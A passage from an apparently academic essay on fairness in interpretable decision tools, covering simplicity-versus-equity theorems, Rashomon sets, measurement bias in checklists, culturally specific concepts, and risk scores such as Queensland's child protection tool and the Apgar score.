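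On that reading, however, a method can earn a "yes" very easily. A neural network that gives everybody the same score also satisfies the four axioms when SHAP explains it, because every input gets a value of zero for every person. Yet the table gives post hoc methods a "no" on counterfactual stability, on the ground that none of them can provably satisfy it for all inputs. The advantage of a points sheet must therefore be that people can check it. Anyone who reads the housing sheet can confirm that it has no item for ethnicity. To test the other three axioms, an auditor also needs to know how often each item applies in each group, but does not have to guess how the model uses the items.

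A "yes" in the table shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular sheet, as Popoola and Sheppard's own discussion of criminal justice shows. They say that systems like COMPAS fail on actionability because prior arrests can reflect racial profiling and a person can't undo them. RiskSLIM's sheet for predicting re-arrest also gives points for prior arrests. Although that sheet is completely readable, many people's totals can fall only when they turn 40.

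Concept bottleneck models belong in a separate row from scoring models, because a network processes the interview notes before the visible calculation starts. Suppose two sets of notes differ only in the applicant's name, and the network gives "socially isolated" a value of 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. The two applicants then get different explanations, so counterfactual stability fails even though no concept mentions ethnicity. The points sheet can't produce this difference for items such as a hospital stay, because the name is not one of its inputs.

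Even the visible part of a concept model guarantees less than a scoring model does, because of concept leakage and because the full list of concepts may be too long to send. If the city sends only the top few, the explanation is again an approximation.

Whether a scoring model is also a concept bottleneck model depends on who fills in the sheet. If the city has a language model read the interview notes and tick the boxes, the scoring model becomes a concept bottleneck model with yes-or-no concepts. If a caseworker ticks them, the step from notes to ticks is just as hidden, and a name could influence the caseworker too. But an applicant can ask the caseworker what a tick was based on, and can ask a different caseworker to redo the interview.

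## Does simplifying a model harm disadvantaged groups?

A short points sheet gives the same total to people with the same ticks, however much they differ in ways the sheet leaves out. This can make selection less accurate and, under certain conditions, less fair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that under those conditions, for every simple rule there is a more complicated one that picks better candidates and more of them from the disadvantaged group. If the result applied widely, a city that chose a short sheet to make its explanations fair would get less fair outcomes.

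### Two theorems about simple rules

In the model, applicants compete for a limited number of places. Each applicant has a list of features, x, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The applicant's true value, f(x), is whatever selection should be based on, such as how well a student would do at a college. Applicants with the same features have the same true value whichever group they belong to, so a college that knew every feature would learn nothing more about that value from group membership.

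D is disadvantaged because valuable features are rarer in it. Write μ(x, A) for the share of all applicants who have the features x and belong to A. The exact condition is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

The ratio of A members to D members rises with each increase in true value. This is stricter than requiring only that D have a lower average.

To simplify, the college sorts applicants into cells and scores everyone in a cell at the average true value of its members. A rule counts as simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as "good grades, any essay" does. Dropping a feature or using a decision tree produces cells of this kind. At least one cell has to pool people with different true values. The college then admits people in order of their cell's score, starting with the highest. Efficiency is the average true value of the people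 it admits, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that every combination of features occurs in both groups and that averages never tie by coincidence. They then prove two theorems:

- Improvement: for every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.
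- Incentive: if a rule ignores group membership and pools people with different true values, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity at some admission rates, and never does the opposite.

### A college that stops reading essays

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group D have good grades. Those with a strong essay have a true value of 1.0, and the others have 0.6. In A, 60 applicants wrote strong essays, and in D, 30 did. The disadvantage condition holds because the ratio of A to D is 60/30 = 2 among applicants with strong essays and 40/70 ≈ 0.57 among the rest.

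The college drops the essay to keep its rule simple. All 200 applicants now share one cell, with an average value of

(90 × 1.0 + 110 × 0.6) / 200 = 0.78

If the college has 100 places and fills them by lottery, about 50 go to D. If it looks at group membership, it sees that average quality is 0.84 in A and 0.72 in D. A college that cares only about quality would then give all 100 places to A. It had no such reason to look at anyone's group while it was reading essays.

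The college can improve on the lottery by reading only the essays from D, admitting the 30 strong writers, and filling the other 70 places by lottery among the remaining 170 applicants. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| How the college fills 100 places | Average value | Places for D |
|---|---|---|
| No essays, lottery | 0.78 | 50 |
| No essays, group A first | 0.84 | 0 |
| D's strong writers first, then lottery | 0.82 | 59 |
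| All strong writers first, then lottery | 0.96 | 36 |

The last row shows that a more complicated rule isn't necessarily fairer. Reading everybody's essay brings in the best students by far, but D gets 14 fewer places than in the lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar example, in which ranking people by their full features is less equitable than a simple rule at one admission rate. They still think it would be misleading to conclude that simple rules are fairer, because a different complicated rule beats the simple one on both student quality and equity.

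### Why the theorems hold

The incentive theorem has the shorter proof. In any cell that pools several combinations of features from both groups, the disadvantage condition implies that members of A have a higher average true value than members of D. Splitting the cell by group ranks the members of A ahead of the members of D, so better candidates get in earlier and candidates from D get in later.

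The proof of the improvement theorem starts with a simple cell that contains both groups. The cell includes the same combinations of features for each group, so some members of the disadvantaged group, D, have the highest true value in the cell. If a few of them are moved into a new cell, they rise in the ranking because their average value is above that of the cell they left. Their value is at least as high as that of the people they pass, and they all come from D, so neither efficiency nor equity falls at any admission rate, and both rise at some rates.

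The harder case is a rule whose pooled cells each contain only one group. Under such a rule, some people in A must score higher than people in D with identical features. Suppose instead that everyone in D scored at least as high as their counterparts in A. Pooling in A produces averages that are too high for the matching people in D, because D has fewer of the valuable combinations. Scores in D would then be higher on average than the true values, which is impossible because each score is the average true value of the people in the cell. So there is always someone in D who can be moved up, or a counterpart in A who can be moved down.

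A lower average for D would not be enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, A averages 0.182 and D averages 0.174, but D averages higher both among people who have the more important of two features (0.825 to 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.050 to 0.047). D's overall average is lower only because a smaller share of its members have that feature. A rule that uses this feature and group membership but drops the other feature favors D, and no other rule is better on both counts.

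The condition can also reverse the expected groups in public services. In supported housing, true value means need. If a minority has greater needs, and its share of applicants rises at each higher level of need, it is formally group A. The improvement theorem would then imply more flats for the majority, and the incentive to use group membership would favor the minority. The theorems are more worrying for jobs, loans and college places, where a history of disadvantage tends to leave people with fewer of the features that decision-makers reward.

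### Missing information or readability?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models in general. But a more general version of the improvement theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and pools people with different true values. That includes a points sheet with no item for group membership, if we treat everyone with the same total as one cell and cells with higher totals have higher average value.

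It also includes a neural network that never receives the essays, because that network can't tell strong writers from weak ones either. The harm therefore comes from missing information, which may affect both readable and unreadable models. A short sheet is more prone to this harm only because it leaves out more information.

In an extreme case, group membership becomes more useful than a real qualification. Suppose a candidate is good if they have at least two of three qualifications, and that 90 percent of A and 10 percent of D have each one. The groups are equally large, and an employer can check only one fact. Of the people with any given qualification, 91 percent are good candidates, compared with 97 percent of the people in A. An employer interested only in quality would therefore check the group, even though group membership adds no information about quality once all three qualifications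 are known.

Something similar may happen in hiring. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a record used race to guess.

### Repairing the harm with group membership

The improved rule in the essay example uses essays only for people from D. It has to treat the groups differently because a strong writer has a one-in-three chance of coming from D, while a weak writer has a 64 percent chance. A rule that ignores group membership can raise quality only by replacing weak writers with strong ones, and D loses places on average with each replacement. The constructions in the general proof also sort people partly by group.

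Some of these constructions also need a lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a rule, slightly less structured than their simple ones, that can be improved only by separating people with the same features and group membership. Two such applicants would get different scores, and the only true explanation for the difference would be chance.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend the use of group membership by arguing that a group could be defined by something other than race or sex, such as coming from a poor district, which many admissions offices already take into account. They add that lawmakers need to know what harm a ban would do before deciding on one.

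In medicine, the harm can be large. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compares models of diabetes risk with and without race and ethnicity. If the model leaves these out, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would get one likely to do them more harm than good.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) work out in *Algorithm Design* when such bans make sense. In their model, a regulator decides which inputs a model may use, and someone else builds the most accurate model from them. Fairness means a small gap between the groups' error rates. The inputs are balanced if the best rule for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. Banning group membership as an input makes things worse for every regulator, however much weight they put on fairness, if and only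 if the remaining inputs are balanced.

If the model is allowed to use group membership, banning any other input that matters to decisions is also worse for every regulator. But if it isn't allowed to, some regulators do best by banning a useful input such as test scores. The essay example shows the same pattern, though it measures fairness by the number of places D gets. A college that isn't allowed to consider group membership can give D 50 places if it drops the essay or 36 if it reads it, so it would drop the essay if it cared enough about equity.

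Requiring an input can also keep people from applying. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) models a test that some groups face more barriers to taking. Dropping the test enlarges the pool of applicants but gives the college less information about each one. In the simulations, this sometimes improves every measure and sometimes worsens every measure, depending on what other information the application contains.

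### When leaving an item out helps

The theorems assume that each cell has the correct average of the true value. Real records may measure something else. Courts, for example, want to predict crime but observe arrests.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when the recorded outcome differs from the true one, dropping an input can make predictions of the true outcome more accurate. For models that are linear in the input, dropping it helps if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is linked to a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse.

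Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because an offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But heavy policing also makes a future arrest more likely. If neighborhood has little effect on crime itself, a model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests will wrongly rate that person as the greater danger.

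If housing applicants who live with relatives have fewer recorded crises but greater need than similar applicants who live alone, deleting "lives with relatives" would make the sheet shorter and more accurate. The records can't show whether this is so, because they don't contain true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, which here would mean assessing some applicants in depth.

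They also tested the idea on an artificial copy of the records behind the commercial healthcare algorithm that used cost to measure need. Both models predicted future medical costs. One had 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the other had 128 inputs about current health only. At every program size, using the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Nobody could read a model with 128 inputs, so the experiment supports choosing inputs carefully rather than using only a few.

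*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels do the most harm when the other inputs strongly reveal group membership. In two datasets where those inputs revealed little about membership, even the most biased labels made no significant difference to the gap between groups. When the inputs did strongly reveal membership, removing the ones most closely tied to it could reduce the harm.

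Good records don't guarantee that a complex model will find the true values either. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) describe how the accuracy gap between an easy group and a hard group can be larger when one model is trained on both than when a separate model is trained on each. In the theorem, the rule that beats every simple rule comes from someone who already knows f, but a city that replaces its sheet with a neural network gets whatever the network learned from the city's records.

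### Choosing among equally accurate models

The theorems compare a simple rule with a better complicated one, but an organization can also compare simple rules with each other. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest possible:

error(h) ≤ error(h*) + ε

where h* is the best model and ε is the extra error the organization will tolerate. Models in the set can treat people very differently. If the best model is wrong about 10 percent of people, another with the same error rate may be wrong about a different 10 percent, and the two then disagree about 20 percent.

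Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, measured how much choice this leaves for scoring models. They used an optimization program to find the most and least favorable sheets for each group among all sheets that were accurate enough. One task was to predict which credit card customers in Taiwan would default. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest achievable gap, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women predicted to default. A negative gap means that the sheet flags women more often. The tolerance is how far a sheet's error may rise from the best sheet's error toward the error of always guessing the more common outcome.

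| Tolerance | Up to 15 weights | Up to 9 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 | no such sheet |
| 5% | −18.5 to +7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to +12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to +13.7 | −17.6 to +5.3 |

With 15 weights, a bank can find accurate scoring sheets that favor either women or men. With nine weights and a tolerance of 10 percent or less, even the sheet most favorable to women flags them slightly more often than men. Limiting a sheet's length can therefore make a gap unavoidable, even without the assumptions behind the theorems.

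Langlade and colleagues call this discrimination "certifiably inevitable", which is too strong. The figures are averages over five training samples of 500 people, and the upper limits of −1.7 and −0.9 varied by about 11 points between samples. Some of the sheets also used sex as an item, and if the law forbids that, the real range may be narrower than the table shows.

On criminal records from Florida, scoring sheets with five weights and a tolerance of 20 percent predicted reoffending for African Americans at least 18.7 percentage points more often than for everyone else. A five-item housing sheet is about as short, so the city should check whether adding a few items would allow a smaller gap. The result also depends on how fairness is measured. On American income data, sheets with fewer than 20 weights always predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, but some correctly identified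 a larger share of high-income women than of high-income men.

Finding a fair model takes a deliberate search. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared random members of the Rashomon set with the fairest one on three datasets and found the random models much less fair. Their method first changes the decisions that reduce accuracy least. If an applicant has a 52 percent chance of repaying a loan, changing "yes" to "no" lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If the chance is 90 percent, the same change lowers it by 0.8. The method eliminated the gap in favorable predictions between groups and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on credit and health data, and by just over two points on income data.

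These figures are a best case, because the method can change any decision and doesn't have to produce a rule that anyone could write down. It also uses group membership directly. A less drastic approach is to train many models without group membership, measure the gap in each and keep the model with the smallest. On the German credit data, repeated sampling within a tolerance of two points could cut the gap by 46 percent.

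Under American law, a lender or employer whose model has unequal effects can defend it as a business necessity, but can still lose if someone shows that a less discriminatory model would meet the same need. Legal scholars disagree about how far a company may use group membership to look for such a model. The city could use applicants' ethnicity to choose between two sheets and then score everyone by the same sheet, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's improved rule would score people differently because of their group.

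### Who gets the readable decision?

Some organizations may prefer to use a readable model only where it works well. A hybrid model applies a few rules first and uses a black box for everyone they don't cover. In one example trained on the Florida records, the first of three rules predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, makes the prediction for anyone the three rules don't cover.

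*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studies hybrid models, which use readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest. The researchers trained thousands of these models with four methods on criminal, income and employment data, and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest share of readable decisions. The gaps were largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. In some models the gap approached 100 percentage points, meaning nearly everyone in one group got a rule and nearly everyone in another got the black box. On the Florida criminal records, one method generally gave African Americans fewer readable decisions than other groups.

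The researchers then required the gap to stay within five points during training. This sharply reduced the gap on new cases, with little loss of accuracy and few extra rules. It often made outcomes fairer too, though not in every setting. In one comparison between men and women in the Florida records, they tightened the limit from 25 points to 5 in the models with the most readable decisions. The gap in how often the models correctly identified people who did reoffend fell from about 25 points to 18, and the gap in predicted reoffending fell from about 22 to 16. Averaged over all levels of readability, the improvement was modest.

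The limit did not reduce arbitrariness for individuals. Many people got a readable decision from some hybrid models and a black-box decision from others with nearly the same accuracy. Whether a refused applicant can see the reason may therefore depend on which of these models the city happened to train.

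## When a concept is culturally specific

A concept is culturally specific when its meaning or outward signs depend on what only some groups know or do. "Socially isolated" is specific in both ways. Caseworkers learn what the term means on an official form, and they look for signs of it, such as living alone, that are common in some communities and rare in others. A city could therefore give every applicant a readable decision and still use terms that describe some applicants' lives better than others'.

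This definition doesn't say who is worse off, or how. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers on cultural bias in language technology and found that researchers often leave that out. Popoola and Sheppard's phrase "culturally specific knowledge" has the same problem, because it could refer to any of four failures:

- Unfamiliar concept: the recipient doesn't have the concept that the explanation uses.
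- Different signs: the recipient has the need or quality in question, but shows it in ways the system doesn't count.
- Missing concept: the list has no place for what matters most in the recipient's situation.
- Rejected judgment: the recipient understands the concept but doesn't accept the judgment built into it.

### Unfamiliar concepts

*An Absence of Mutual Respect* (2008) shows how badly unfamiliar concepts can impede understanding. ARDS, an Aboriginal development organization in northern Australia, talked with 200 Yolŋu people about 30 English words that courts there use constantly. The Yolŋu are the Indigenous people of north-east Arnhem Land, and almost all of them speak English as a second language. More than 95 percent could not give the correct meaning.

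One young man thought "bail" meant he had been bailed out of trouble, so he didn't return to court. When the police came to arrest him, he thought the arrest was unjust, resisted, and punched an officer, which led to new charges. Of 25 responses about "bail", 80 percent were wrong or gave a meaning from another context. Some people thought pleading guilty would get them out of prison and pleading not guilty would put them in. Such mistakes can be worse than not knowing a word at all, because people who realize they don't understand a word can ask about it.

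But technical terms exclude almost everyone. Many native English speakers couldn't define "surety" or "remand" either, and ARDS didn't test any native speakers. If only 5 percent of each group understands a word, an explanation that uses it is equally bad for both groups. Many participants had also come to ARDS because they or their relatives were already in legal trouble, so the results may not represent the Yolŋu as a whole.

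Some of the mistakes, however, had causes that native English speakers don't share. Yolŋu languages have no prefixes, and many listeners missed the "un-" in "unlawful". A father who had worked on cattle stations heard that his sons had been "charged" and thought of wild bulls. So there is probably a gap between the groups, though the study can't show how large it is.

People can also learn concepts. The father understood the sentence about his sons once ARDS explained it in his own language, and ARDS's *Past Projects* describes radio programs that teach legal terms to Yolŋu listeners. But people need to learn the concepts in time. The same page describes a man who did not know what "bail" meant when he asked for help with seven bail documents and seven warrants for his son's failures to appear in court. An interpreter may not be enough either, since only 17 percent of the responses from interpreters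 and translators were correct.

Translation is hardest when the other language has no matching concept. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of cultural understanding for language models, built in part by sorting pairs of Chinese and Spanish concepts into three kinds. Some pairs match fully, and some overlap, as with the Chinese *guójiā*, which can correspond to either "nation" or "state" in Spanish. In the third kind, which the paper calls cultural vacancy, a concept has no counterpart. The paper's example is the Chinese *yuan*, which a translator should not simply render as *destino*, the Spanish for "destiny".

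People can have a condition that their language has no word for. According to WGBH's *Why Cambodians Never Get Depressed* (2015), Cambodians experience what Americans call depression, but Khmer has no direct translation for it. People may say instead that "the water in my heart has fallen". A housing applicant who says this needs a caseworker who knows what it means. If the caseworker writes it down literally, a model that reads the notes may give "depressed" too low a value, and the refusal letter will accurately report that mistaken value.

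Dominik (2025) uses the term "interpretive injustice" for misreadings in which someone interprets a person's words with another group's concepts, despite relevant differences between the two. Dominik argues that such a misreading can be a moral wrong even when it isn't part of a pattern. A comparison of group averages could miss an isolated case.

### The same need with different signs

A person can understand an explanation fully and still be at a disadvantage because the system measures the wrong things. Bhandari describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models scored transcripts of job interviews from India and the United Kingdom. Changing only the candidates' names made no difference, but the Indian candidates' style of speaking led to significantly lower scores. The models gave higher scores for varied vocabulary and complex sentences. These may be poor signs of ability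 in some groups, but proving this would require comparing equally able candidates.

Psychologists have a formal version of this comparison, called measurement invariance. An item on a test or checklist has this property if people with the same underlying trait are equally likely to meet it, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no item X, a trait T and any two groups a and b,

P( X = 1 | T = t, group a ) = P( X = 1 | T = t, group b )

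for every level t of the trait. The formula resembles the one for explanation invariance, with a tick in place of the explanation and the underlying trait in place of the relevant features. When the equality fails, the item shows differential item functioning, or DIF. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, distinguish this from impact, which is a difference in scores that comes from a real difference in the trait.

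Suppose the city replaces the single box for "socially isolated" with five questions and counts anyone with at least four ticks as isolated. The table shows how likely equally isolated people from two groups are to get each tick. One group usually lives in small households and the other in large ones.

| Item | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| Has nobody to confide in | 0.6 | 0.6 |
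| Has nobody to call in an emergency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Feels lonely most days | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lives alone | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Eats most meals alone | 0.8 | 0.4 |

There are two ways to reach four ticks. A person can meet all of the first three items and at least one of the last two, or exactly two of the first three and both of the last two. If the items are independent among people with the same need, the chance of meeting all of the first three is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance of meeting exactly two is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The share who qualify is then

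small households: 0.216 × 0.96 + 0.432 × 0.64 = 0.484

large households: 0.216 × 0.64 + 0.432 × 0.16 = 0.207

So 48 percent of the first group qualify and 21 percent of the second, although everyone is equally isolated. The groups' average numbers of ticks, 3.4 and 2.6, differ by less than one. These figures assume that the items are independent, but people who live alone usually eat alone too. If those two items always went together, the shares would be 52 and 26 percent, so the assumption doesn't affect the result much.

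Every line of this checklist remains readable. A refused applicant can check that "lives alone: no" is true and that there are only three ticks. An appeal that rechecks the facts will also confirm the refusal, because all the facts are correct. But living with others is weak evidence against isolation in that applicant's community, and the checklist doesn't show this.

Lowering the cutoff to three ticks would raise the shares to 82 and 54 percent, still 28 points apart. The city could instead balance the list by replacing "eats most meals alone" with an item that favors the second group, such as "has to hide problems from people at home". If 40 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second meet it, 33 percent of each group will qualify.

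*When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) compared five analyses of the same data from the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning given in English and Spanish. In all five, naming the season, state and city was easier for English speakers, while repeating a phrase was easier for Spanish speakers. The Spanish phrase is easier to say than the English one, "no ifs, ands, or buts". These biases almost exactly canceled out across the whole test.

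Borsboom warns that such a balance exists only for groups. It does not help a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis because of ethnicity. Removing an item can also upset the balance. If the city deleted "lives alone" from its balanced checklist and required three of the remaining four ticks, 39 percent of the small-household group would qualify, compared with 56 percent of the other group.

Sometimes groups answer an item differently because they compare themselves with different people. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a psychologist who tries to measure height with the item "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman of 5.8 feet may think of a women's team and say yes, while a man of the same height thinks of a men's team and says no. The item is biased as a measure of height, but it may be a good measure of how tall people are for their sex.

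"Gets few visits" could work the same way. Say people in one community average 10 visits a week from relatives, with a standard deviation of 3, and people in another average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who gets 6 visits is 1.3 standard deviations below average in the first community and 1 above average in the second. If the city wants to know who lacks practical help, it should ask for the number of visits. If it wants to know who feels cut off, it may need the comparison with neighbors, and deleting the item would throw away useful information.

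### A real difference or a biased item?

A group may score lower because it really has less of the trait. Asian Americans, for example, have lower recorded rates of depression than European Americans. Kalibatseva, Leong and Ham, in *A symptom profile of depression among Asian Americans*, note that this could instead be because the measurements don't work equally well in both groups. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to compare people who have the same level of the trait, but nobody can observe the trait directly.

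The usual solution is to match people on items that seem unbiased, known as anchors. In the isolation checklist, an analyst could take everyone who meets the first three items and find that 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other live alone. This works only if the anchors are in fact unbiased. Suppose that equally isolated people met each of the five items with probability 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Among people who met exactly three items, 60 percent of each group would meet any given item. A test that matched people on their totals would therefore detect no bias, even though the checklist would make the second group look less isolated than it is.

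Even good tests of DIF can lead to different conclusions. The five analyses that Borsboom compared agreed on only 9 of 21 items, mainly because they used different criteria for how much bias counts. With a large enough sample, almost any item will show a statistically significant difference.

In practice, a gap between groups can be hard to interpret. Child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, used a points tool called the Family Risk Assessment to decide which families needed intervention. It adds points for items such as past investigations and a parent's criminal record. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, followed 17,851 children for a year after an investigation. Of the tool's 28 items, 21 were significantly more common among Indigenous children. Among children whom the agency did not investigate again,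 the tool had recommended intervention for 48.9 percent of Indigenous children and 31.7 percent of the others. Jenkins and Tilbury conclude that the tool discriminated indirectly.

These error rates show an unequal burden, but they don't show that the items were biased. The agency investigated 28 percent of the Indigenous children again, compared with 21 percent of the others. When one group has a higher rate of the outcome, even a tool with unbiased items will often flag more of its members, including more who don't have the outcome. Among children for whom the tool recommended intervention, however, the error rate was lower for the Indigenous children. Based on the published counts, 33 percent of them were investigated again, compared with 25 percent of the others.

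That doesn't prove a real difference in risk either, because the recorded outcome was another investigation, not harm to a child. Who gets investigated depends partly on whom neighbors report and whom the agency already watches. To test the items for bias, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the agency's decisions.

### Concepts missing from the list

Hermeneutical injustice is one of Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes it as the harm people suffer when a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly keeps them from understanding their own experience or explaining it to others. For instance, before doctors recognized postpartum depression, women who had it struggled to understand it, and their husbands and doctors regarded them with suspicion.

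*Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) retells Fricker's best-known case. Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University because a professor kept groping her. When she claimed unemployment insurance, an investigator asked why she had quit. She could say only that her reasons were personal, and he refused the claim. The term "sexual harassment" did not exist yet. A group of women coined it after Wood sought their help in 1975.

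Clanchy breaks Fricker's account into four conditions. The person has an interest in making something about themselves understood. A gap in the shared concepts prevents this. The gap exists because some group has been shut out of the work that produces shared concepts, in fields such as law, politics and journalism. The person also belongs to that group.

A checklist can create such a gap even when every question on it is clear. In a scene that Clanchy quotes from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, a man phones the police about a stalker. The officer works through a list, asking whether the stalker has harmed him, threatened him, damaged property or tried to blackmail him. The man truthfully answers no each time, and the officer says it is not a police matter. The stalking gets worse and ends in an attempted murder.

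Credit scoring is a more ordinary example. In an informal lending circle, twelve people might each pay in $200 a month and take turns collecting the $2,400. Someone who collects in the second month has paid in only $400 and repays the other $2,000 over the next ten months. A member who has done this for years without missing a payment is probably a good risk. But if a bank's score sheet covers only credit cards and bank loans, this applicant gets no points, and the explanation accurately gives "no credit history" as the reason for the score. If the bank treats "credit history" as a sign of reliability, this is also a case of different signs of the same quality. Either way, the bank has to learn about lending circles before it can fix the sheet.

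The omission can harm some people even though the sheet is the same for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a conceptual gap to a free health service that excludes dental care. Everyone has the same gap in coverage, but it harms only people who can't afford a dentist.

A missing concept can make the explanation itself unfair. Epistemic accessibility includes the ability to contest a decision, and someone whose best argument relies on a concept the form leaves out is less able to do that. Popoola and Sheppard, however, treat the choice of which features to include as a separate, earlier problem.

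Members of the group may already have the concept, in which case the remedy is for the bank to ask them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Elizabeth Anderson's argument that segregated groups can develop good accounts of their own lives that more advantaged people don't understand.

### Judgments that people reject

Suppose a child protection form adds a point for "unstable care" when a child often sleeps in other households. In a community where grandparents and aunts help raise children, parents may understand this item perfectly and still think it is wrong, because they regard the arrangement as good care. Explaining the form more clearly would make the disagreement more obvious without resolving it.

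The Australian Centre for Child Protection's *Child protection risk assessment and Australian First Nations families* argues that risk assessments often reflect "Eurocentric, middle-class norms" and that agencies misunderstand how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander families raise children. AbSec, an Aboriginal organization for child and family services in New South Wales, has called on the state to scrap its structured risk tools. AbSec says Queensland dropped a similar tool in 2022 after it was found to be racially biased.

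In the Queensland data, though, workers ticked the items that most obviously involved judging parents at similar rates for Indigenous and other children. They ticked "excessive or inappropriate discipline" for 5.0 percent of Indigenous children and 4.6 percent of others, and "domineering parent" for 1.4 and 1.3 percent. The largest gap was in past contact with the agency, where 62 percent of Indigenous children had at least two earlier investigations, compared with 43 percent of the others. Some of those investigations may have started with a contested judgment, but the tool counted them as plain facts.

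Queensland also told its workers to apply a "cultural lens" to the tool and let them depart from its recommendations, but the instruction did not remove the gap in errors. When the tool recommended intervention, workers intervened for 37.1 percent of Indigenous children and 38.9 percent of others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A judgment isn't unfair just because the person being judged rejects it. A parent who thinks beatings are good for children also rejects the word "excessive". Evidence can sometimes settle whether an item belongs in a risk score. If children who sleep in several households come to no more harm than similar children who don't, then sleeping in several households shouldn't count towards the score. But evidence can't settle how much independence or privacy a child ought to have, so it matters whether the families had any say in what the form includes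 on those questions.

### When cultural specificity is unfair

Some explanations should use culturally specific concepts. A driving examiner can fail someone for not knowing the local rule about who goes first, because drivers need to know it. Cultural specificity makes an explanation unfair when three conditions hold:

1. Among people who are alike in everything the decision should depend on, members of one group are less likely to understand the concept, to meet it, or to find a place for their situation on the list.
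2. This affects the decision or their ability to contest it.
3. The knowledge or practice they lack is not something the decision should legitimately depend on.

The word "bail" clearly meets the last two conditions. It probably meets the first, but ARDS would need a comparison group to show it. The isolation checklist meets all three because the example assumes equal need. A real city would have to establish equal need with in-depth interviews. The parents and the agency disagree about whether "unstable care" meets the third condition.

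The first condition compares groups, but groups are not culturally uniform. In the example, 40 percent of isolated people in the large-household group live alone. If the city gave everyone in that group an extra tick, it would also help these people, whom the checklist already recognizes, and it would miss a majority applicant who is lonely in a shared house. Clanchy's main argument supports including that applicant, since Clanchy would drop Fricker's last condition and accept that a gap caused by one group's exclusion can also wrong someone outside the group. The city should ask about the practice itself, such as who is at home and whether they help, and use group comparisons to find out where its questions fail.

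An organization can meet these conditions without being much to blame. Borsboom expects nearly every selection procedure to have some bias, and a city with forty flats and several hundred applicants has to use one. He advises choosing the least biased instrument available, which the city can do only if it has measured the bias in each.

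## Point scores tested across groups: newborns, homeless people and prisoners

The items in many of the scores that hospitals, housing agencies and prisons use are public, so researchers can check whether the scores work equally well for different groups. They have examined the Apgar score, which rates the health of newborns, a questionnaire that ranks homeless Americans for housing, and tools that Canadian prisons use to predict reoffending. Critics object that the developers of all three worked mainly with one population and then applied the scores or tools to everyone.

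### The Apgar score and the word "pink"

A doctor, nurse or midwife gives a newborn zero, one or two points for each of five signs: heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, response to stimulation and skin color. Five minutes after birth, a total of 7 to 10 counts as normal, 4 to 6 as intermediate and 0 to 3 as low. For color, a baby who is blue or pale all over gets no points, one with a pink body but blue hands and feet gets one point, and one who is "pink all over" gets two.

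The color item in the Apgar score is meant to detect cyanosis, a bluish tint caused by lack of oxygen, but a Black baby can have plenty of oxygen without looking pink. The item has the same fault as "lives alone" in the isolation checklist, because it treats a sign common in one population as the norm for all. Skin color isn't culture, so this is not strictly a case of culturally specific knowledge.

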